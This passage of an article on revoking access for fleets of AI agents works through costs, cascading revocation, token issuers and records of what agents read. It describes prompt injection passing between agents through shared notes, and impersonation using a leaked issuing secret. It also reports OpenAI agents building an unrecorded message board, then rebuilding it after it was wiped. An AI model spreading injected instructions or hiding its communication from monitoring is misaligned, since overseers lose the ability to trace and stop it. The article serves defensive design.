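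Ghifiardi then ran three tests in which language models controlled several attacking agents and one legitimate agent. In one test, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the decoy instead and lost its access. The agent ran on a small model with four billion parameters, and one case can't establish an error rate, but it shows that an agent can trigger an alarm without being compromised. Ghifiardi therefore recommends reversible responses, such as the 15-minute block, which would cost the refund company $12.50 for one agent.

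Even a correct alarm may identify only the last agent in a chain. Agent 5 might read a hidden instruction to send a refund and save it in a shared note, and agent 17 might then read the note and send the refund. The log correctly records agent 17 as the sender, but revoking its key doesn't stop agent 5 from writing more notes.

### Where the sharing survives

A company can give every agent its own identity and still have the agents share a credential. For example, a gateway can add the same payments key to every agent's requests. hoop.dev, which develops such a gateway, recommends this setup in *Non-human identity vs shared service accounts*. The agents never hold the key, and the company can cut off one agent by disabling its identity at the gateway. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this approach credential separation.

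The payments service still sees a single caller. If its fraud team becomes suspicious, its only option is to suspend the shared key, which stops all 40 agents. The low threshold therefore applies to the company's decisions but not to the service's. As Reid and colleagues point out, an organisation can act alone only within its own boundary. The company could ask the service to contact it with the number of the suspicious request before suspending the key, but the service doesn't have to agree.

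In another arrangement, the agents have separate short-lived tokens but get them all with the same long-lived secret. Entra, Microsoft's identity service, makes this possible. An operator creates a "blueprint" for one kind of agent, and the blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant (one organisation's part of Entra). According to Microsoft, an agent identity has no credentials of its own. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains how an agent gets a token:

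1. A program sends Entra the blueprint's secret and the number of the agent identity it wants to use.
2. Entra returns an intermediate token.
3. The program exchanges this for an access token in that agent's name.

Each access token identifies one agent, but anyone who has the blueprint's secret can choose which one. If the refund company put the secret in the settings file that all 40 agents read, agent 17 could get a token as agent 23. Disabling agent 17's identity wouldn't stop an attacker who had copied the secret, because the other 39 identities would still work. The company would have to remove the secret from the blueprint, and then none of the agents could get new tokens.

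For production use, Microsoft recommends a managed identity, which lets a program get tokens without a secret that the operator has to manage, so the settings file no longer needs to contain one. But the program that requests tokens should also be separate from the agents and give each agent tokens only in that agent's name.

Some blueprints serve several organisations. If a software vendor's blueprint had 250 agents in each of ten customers' tenants, one stolen credential would give access to 2,500 identities. Datadog Security Labs compares this risk to Midnight Blizzard, an earlier intrusion in which a compromised application in one tenant led to high privileges in another. Datadog sells security monitoring, and its article describes a possible attack on a blueprint, not a real one.

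| Layout | Who can stop one agent by revoking its access | Who can tell which agent acted | Who still sees a single caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key copied to 40 agents | Nobody | Nobody, from the key alone | The payments service |
| Separate tokens for a gateway, one key behind it | The company | The company | The payments service |
| Separate tokens, with the issuing secret in every agent | The issuer, unless the attacker has the secret | Nobody reliably, because any agent can use any name | The issuer |
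| Separate tokens, with the issuing secret outside the agents | The issuer | The issuer and the payments service | Nobody |
| A separate key for each agent at the payments service | The company and the payments service | The company and the payments service | Nobody |

### When the whole fleet may be compromised

All 40 refund agents run the same model with the same instructions, and they may read the same documents and notes. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security, points out that a shared model, prompt or poisoned source can cause related failures in several agents even if they never cooperate. It also covers attacks that spread from one agent to the next.

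Suppose each of the other 39 agents has a 0.1 probability of also being compromised. After the company revokes agent 17's key, an average of 39 × 0.1 = 3.9 compromised agents keep working.

Each of the other 39 agents has a 10% chance of being compromised, far above the new threshold of 1.2%, so the company should revoke all 39 keys. This costs 39 × 150 = $5,850, whereas checking first would cost 3.9 × 12,150 = $47,385 on average. With the $150 for agent 17, the outage costs $6,000, the same as with a shared key. Separate keys stop saving money on the outage once the expected number of compromised agents among the other 39 exceeds 39/81, or about 0.5.

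The same average can describe two different situations. If each agent has its own 10% chance of meeting a hostile message, the chance that all 39 are sound is 0.9³⁹, or about 1.6%, and the company has to examine every agent. But if they all depend on one document, there may be a 10% chance that all 39 are compromised and a 90% chance that none is, so examining one agent shows whether all of them are compromised. If this takes ten minutes, the average cost is $1,300 in misuse and $585 for the possible outage, which makes examining one agent first cheaper than revoking everything at once.

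*AgentCity (2026)*, a proposal for governing large groups of agents, describes an extreme case in which someone tampers with a model before its provider releases it. Every agent that uses the model may then fail in the same way at the same moment. The proposal recommends using models from several providers, so that one compromised provider can't affect every agent. If the refund company did this, it would have to test and maintain its instructions on each model.

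What the company should revoke depends on what the compromised agents have in common:

| Cause | What to revoke |
|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in one customer's message | The instance that read it |
| A poisoned document or note | Every instance that read it |
| Altered instructions or tools | The configuration, such as version 12 |
| A compromised model | Every configuration that uses the model |

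Surapani and colleagues include leaked credentials, poisoned memory, and a changed prompt or model among the reasons to revoke an agent's access. If agents' names begin with their configuration, one rule can block every agent running version 12. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes how an Entra administrator can disable one agent identity, disable a blueprint and thereby all its agents, or block every agent identity in the tenant.

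Even the widest block may miss agents built with older versions of Microsoft's tools, because they can have ordinary application identities, which a rule for agent identities wouldn't cover. Microsoft also warns that a block can push teams to build new agents under ordinary application identities, where they are harder to find.

### Tracing what the agents have read

To revoke every instance that read a poisoned document, the company needs a record of what each instance read. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) built a system, described in *Airlock*, that keeps such a record and traces bad data forward from its source.

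They tested it on a smart-home service with three agents. A planning agent produced a device schedule with a corrupted entry. An assistant that controlled a desk lamp read the schedule and kept it in memory, while an automation agent controlled two other devices and never read it. The alarm correctly identified the schedule as faulty, but only 15 seconds after the assistant had begun answering users. The results are averages over five runs:

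| Response | Corrupted lamp commands after the alarm | Commands from the unaffected automation agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule at its source | 13 | 10 |
| Block every device | 0 | 0 |
| Stop everything the schedule had reached | 0 | 10 |

Blocking the source was enough when the alarm came before the assistant read the schedule, but it prevented nothing once the assistant had the schedule in memory. Revoking only agent 17's key would similarly be too late if the agent had already passed the hidden instruction to others.

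The system needs an alarm that correctly identifies the bad data and a record of everything the agents exchange. Zhan and colleagues also exclude from their analysis agents that actively try to evade the system. If two agents passed messages through a channel that the system didn't record, as OpenAI's agents did on their improvised board, the system would not detect the connection between them.

### What a revoked agent leaves behind

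Revoking Agent 17's key may not stop work the agent has already started. Before the company revoked the key, the agent could have scheduled a refund for midnight, started a sub-agent to look up bank details, and obtained a separate token for the email service. The refund, the sub-agent and the token may all still work without the key.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, tested several ways of stopping an action that an agent has already scheduled. In two runs the operator only cancelled the task, and in another it withdrew the agent's authority centrally but not at the service that would carry out the action. The action went through in all three. It failed when the service also checked, just before acting, whether the authority was still valid. The tests were simulated, but any service that checks authority only when it accepts a job will still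 carry out that job if the authority is withdrawn later.

The operator may also be unable to tell whether everything has stopped. Zhu and Wang propose three possible answers: stopped, still active and unknown. If a service doesn't reply, the operator should treat the answer as "unknown", not as success.

Cascading revocation withdraws the authority that other agents received from the revoked one. The obvious method is to stop every agent that agent 17 authorised, then every agent those authorised, and so on. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) shows that this can stop too many agents. Suppose agents 5 and 17 both authorised the same bank-details checker, which then started its own sub-agent. Revoking agent 17 this way stops both the checker and the sub-agent, although agent 5 is still entitled to use them.

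Revocation can also stop too few agents. If agent 17 authorised an agent at another company, and the refund company searches only its own records, the outside agent keeps working.

Liu and colleagues propose an exact rule. Let *G* be the network of authorisations and let reach(*G*) be all the agents whose authority traces back to a trusted starting point. If the company withdraws an authorisation *e*, then

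*agents to stop = reach(G) − reach(G without e)*

An agent stops only if it has lost every valid route to its authority. Withdrawing agent 17's authorisation of the checker stops no agent, because the route through agent 5 remains. If the company withdraws both authorisations at once, it has to remove both before working out which agents stop. If it assessed each withdrawal separately, it would find that neither stops any agent, and the checker would wrongly keep working.

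In a test with LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows, the rule did not stop any of the 320 shared agents that the obvious method would have stopped. The 500 recorded runs were 25 set-ups repeated 20 times each, so they are weaker evidence than 500 different set-ups would be.

The rule determines which agents still have authority, but not which are safe. If agent 17 passed a hidden instruction to the checker, the checker may be compromised even though agent 5 legitimately authorised it. After a compromise, the company should therefore stop both the agents that have lost their authority and those that received data from agent 17.

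This requires records made before anything goes wrong:

| Record | What the company uses it for |
|---|---|
| Each authorisation, with the giver, the receiver and the permissions, signed by the giver | Finding agents that have lost their authority |
| A complete list of the authorisations each agent has accepted | Detecting a missing entry |
| Each token exchange and scheduled job, with the instance that requested it | Cancelling what agent 17 left behind |
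| What each agent read and who wrote it | Finding agents that agent 17 may have misled |
| Each withdrawal, with its time | Rejecting authorisations that are no longer valid |

South warns that a revoked identity can keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems, which an attacker might later reactivate, and recommends removing the identity permanently. Surapani and colleagues prefer to separate "suspended" from "retired" agents, so that revoking access doesn't delete the audit records. The company can meet both aims by removing every permission and trust relationship while keeping the identity's name and history.

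### Restarts and restored copies

When a container stops, Kubernetes normally starts a replacement. The replacement runs the same code under the same service account, so it passes attestation and receives a new identity. If it also takes over agent 17's queue or memory, the compromise effectively continues under an identity that has not been revoked. The company should therefore pause automatic restarts before it revokes the key, and start the replacement from clean data.

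OpenAI had a similar problem before the intrusion at Hugging Face. Zhan and colleagues recount that OpenAI halted the experiments in which agents had been exchanging messages and wiped the store they had used. Within two days, newly started agents had built another message board. Ending the old instances evidently hadn't removed whatever led agents to build one.

Copying or restoring an agent can also multiply its permissions. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and creates two successors. If each successor receives its parent's permissions, together they can spend 200. Under the paper's proposed rules, the successors would have to split whatever the parent had left, and a copy restored from an old version couldn't regain the budget its predecessor had already spent.

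The same rules cover a descendant that was offline when the company revoked its ancestor. It might return a day later with a token that still looks valid. Before each action, the service would have to check the agent's full line of descent and refuse the action if any ancestor had lost the authority the agent relied on. The prototype gave the expected answer in all 32 prepared cases, which shows that the rules work as designed when the records are complete. However, an operator that copies agents informally won't have complete records.

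### When the issuer is compromised

Forty separate identities usually come from one issuer, and an attacker who controls it can certify a key in any agent's name. The agents then, in effect, share a credential again. Revoking one certificate achieves little because the attacker can make another, and the logs are unreliable because any name in them may be forged.

The company then has to replace the issuer's signing key and every certificate made with it, which stops every agent that depends on the issuer. If 400 agents across the company depend on it, the outage costs 400 × 50 × 3 = $60,000. If a compromised issuer causes losses of $20,000 an hour, misuse during a six-hour check costs $120,000. The threshold is 60,000 / 180,000, or one third, the same as for 40 agents with a shared key.

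An issuer is still safer than a shared key because it is harder to compromise. Forty agents hold the shared key, and any of them might reveal it because they read messages from strangers. The issuer reads no customer messages, and the company can keep its signing key in a security chip. A separate issuer for each department would also limit the outage, though each one would need staff to run it.

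### What separate identities cost

Few people have measured this overhead. Oswal and Cadeddu describe it from experience but give no figures. In their system, a helper program must run beside every agent to obtain its credentials, and they call this requirement the largest obstacle to adoption they have met. An agent under their controls needs several times as much code as one without them, but most of the code is reusable, so the tenth agent takes a small fraction of the effort the first did.

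*AgentDID (2026)*, which proposes decentralised identities for agents, argues that large numbers of simultaneous agents put more load on central authentication systems, but it gives no measurements. With five-minute tokens, even 10,000 agents would need only about 33 renewals a second on average, which an ordinary authorization server can probably handle.

Simultaneous starts are more dangerous. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes a test in which 16 agents on one machine depended on the same security device. When they started at once, their requests collided, the device's answers were lost, and all 16 agents halted although the device was genuine. The developers fixed this by letting only one program on the machine communicate with the device. In a later test they removed the device, and the system stopped all 16 agents, the first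 after 293 milliseconds.

Dependence on the issuer can be expensive even without an attack, because an outage there stops every agent. If the issuer is available 99.9% of the time, it is down for 8.76 hours a year, which costs 40 × 50 × 8.76 = $17,520 in idle agents. Each targeted revocation saves $5,850 compared with cancelling a shared key, so separate identities break even at about three revocations a year. At 99.99% availability, the downtime costs $1,752, and one revocation more than covers it.

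Log volume is a smaller concern. If each log entry gains a 60-byte identifier and each agent makes a call every five minutes, the identifiers add about 0.7 megabytes a day. Records of everything the agents read take up much more space, but they needn't slow the agents down much. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, the system that kept these records had completion times within 8.5% of those of a standard agent-to-agent protocol, and was sometimes faster.

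Revoked agents can also add to the log, because they may keep sending requests. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, three blocked agents made 58 more requests. Oswal and Cadeddu's related log of refused actions keeps a single entry for each type of action, so that an agent stuck in a loop can't fill it.

Staff also have to check that revocation works. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that one of their verification programs checked nothing for 50 days while reporting that it was ready. A company could have 40 separate identities and discover during an incident that the service doesn't check them. The company can test for this by revoking a working agent's credential and confirming that the agent's next request fails.

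Identifiers can also reveal information about the people agents work for. If an employee's assistant uses the same identifier at a travel site, a pharmacy and a recruitment site, the three businesses can combine their records about her, even if none of them knows her name. The company can prevent this by using a different random identifier for each service and keeping a private list that connects them. Outside investigators then need the company's help to follow the agent from one service to another. The refund agents pose less privacy risk because each one serves many customers.

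### When a shared credential is tolerable

These costs can exceed the benefit when agents are few, low-risk and easy to restart. Suppose three agents summarise public web pages and share a key that can only read a public database. Each idle agent costs $10 an hour, and replacing the key takes six minutes (0.1 hours). Cancelling the shared key stops all three agents and costs 3 × $10 × 0.1 = $3, while cancelling a separate key would stop one agent and cost $1. Setting up separate identities could easily take a day of engineering, which savings of $2 per alarm are unlikely to repay.

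Some sellers of agent controls accept part of this argument. Oswal and Cadeddu consider their own system unnecessary if an agent has a small, fixed set of actions, works within one organisation, and never has to prove its conduct to an outsider, because simple checks inside the agent's program are then enough. hoop.dev is stricter. It accepts a shared account only when a single workload uses it for a narrow purpose, and never for a fleet of agents that accesses production systems.

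However, an easy restart solves only the revocation problem. If one of the three agents posts a false summary, the company still can't tell from the key which one did it. Companies also tend to keep sharing a key after the conditions that justified it have changed. hoop.dev observes that shared accounts gain permissions over time, because adding one is easier than working out which program needs what, and that companies rarely change a credential when several programs depend on it. Three harmless agents can become 40 agents that issue refunds, all using the original key. A company that tolerates sharing should therefore decide in advance which changes would end it, such as adding a fourth agent, granting permission to write data, or giving the agents access to text from strangers.

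Sharing within small groups is a compromise. With the original figures for the refund agents, the threshold falls quickly as the groups get smaller:

| Agents per key | Number of keys | Cost of revoking one key | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | $6,000 | 33% |
| 10 | 4 | $1,500 | 11% |
| 5 | 8 | $750 | 5.9% |
| 1 | 40 | $150 | 1.2% |

Four keys achieve about two-thirds of the possible reduction, and an administrator can create them by hand at a service that doesn't support automatic issuing. They can also help with attribution if the company divides each machine's ten agents among them, because the source address and the key together then narrow the candidates to two or three.
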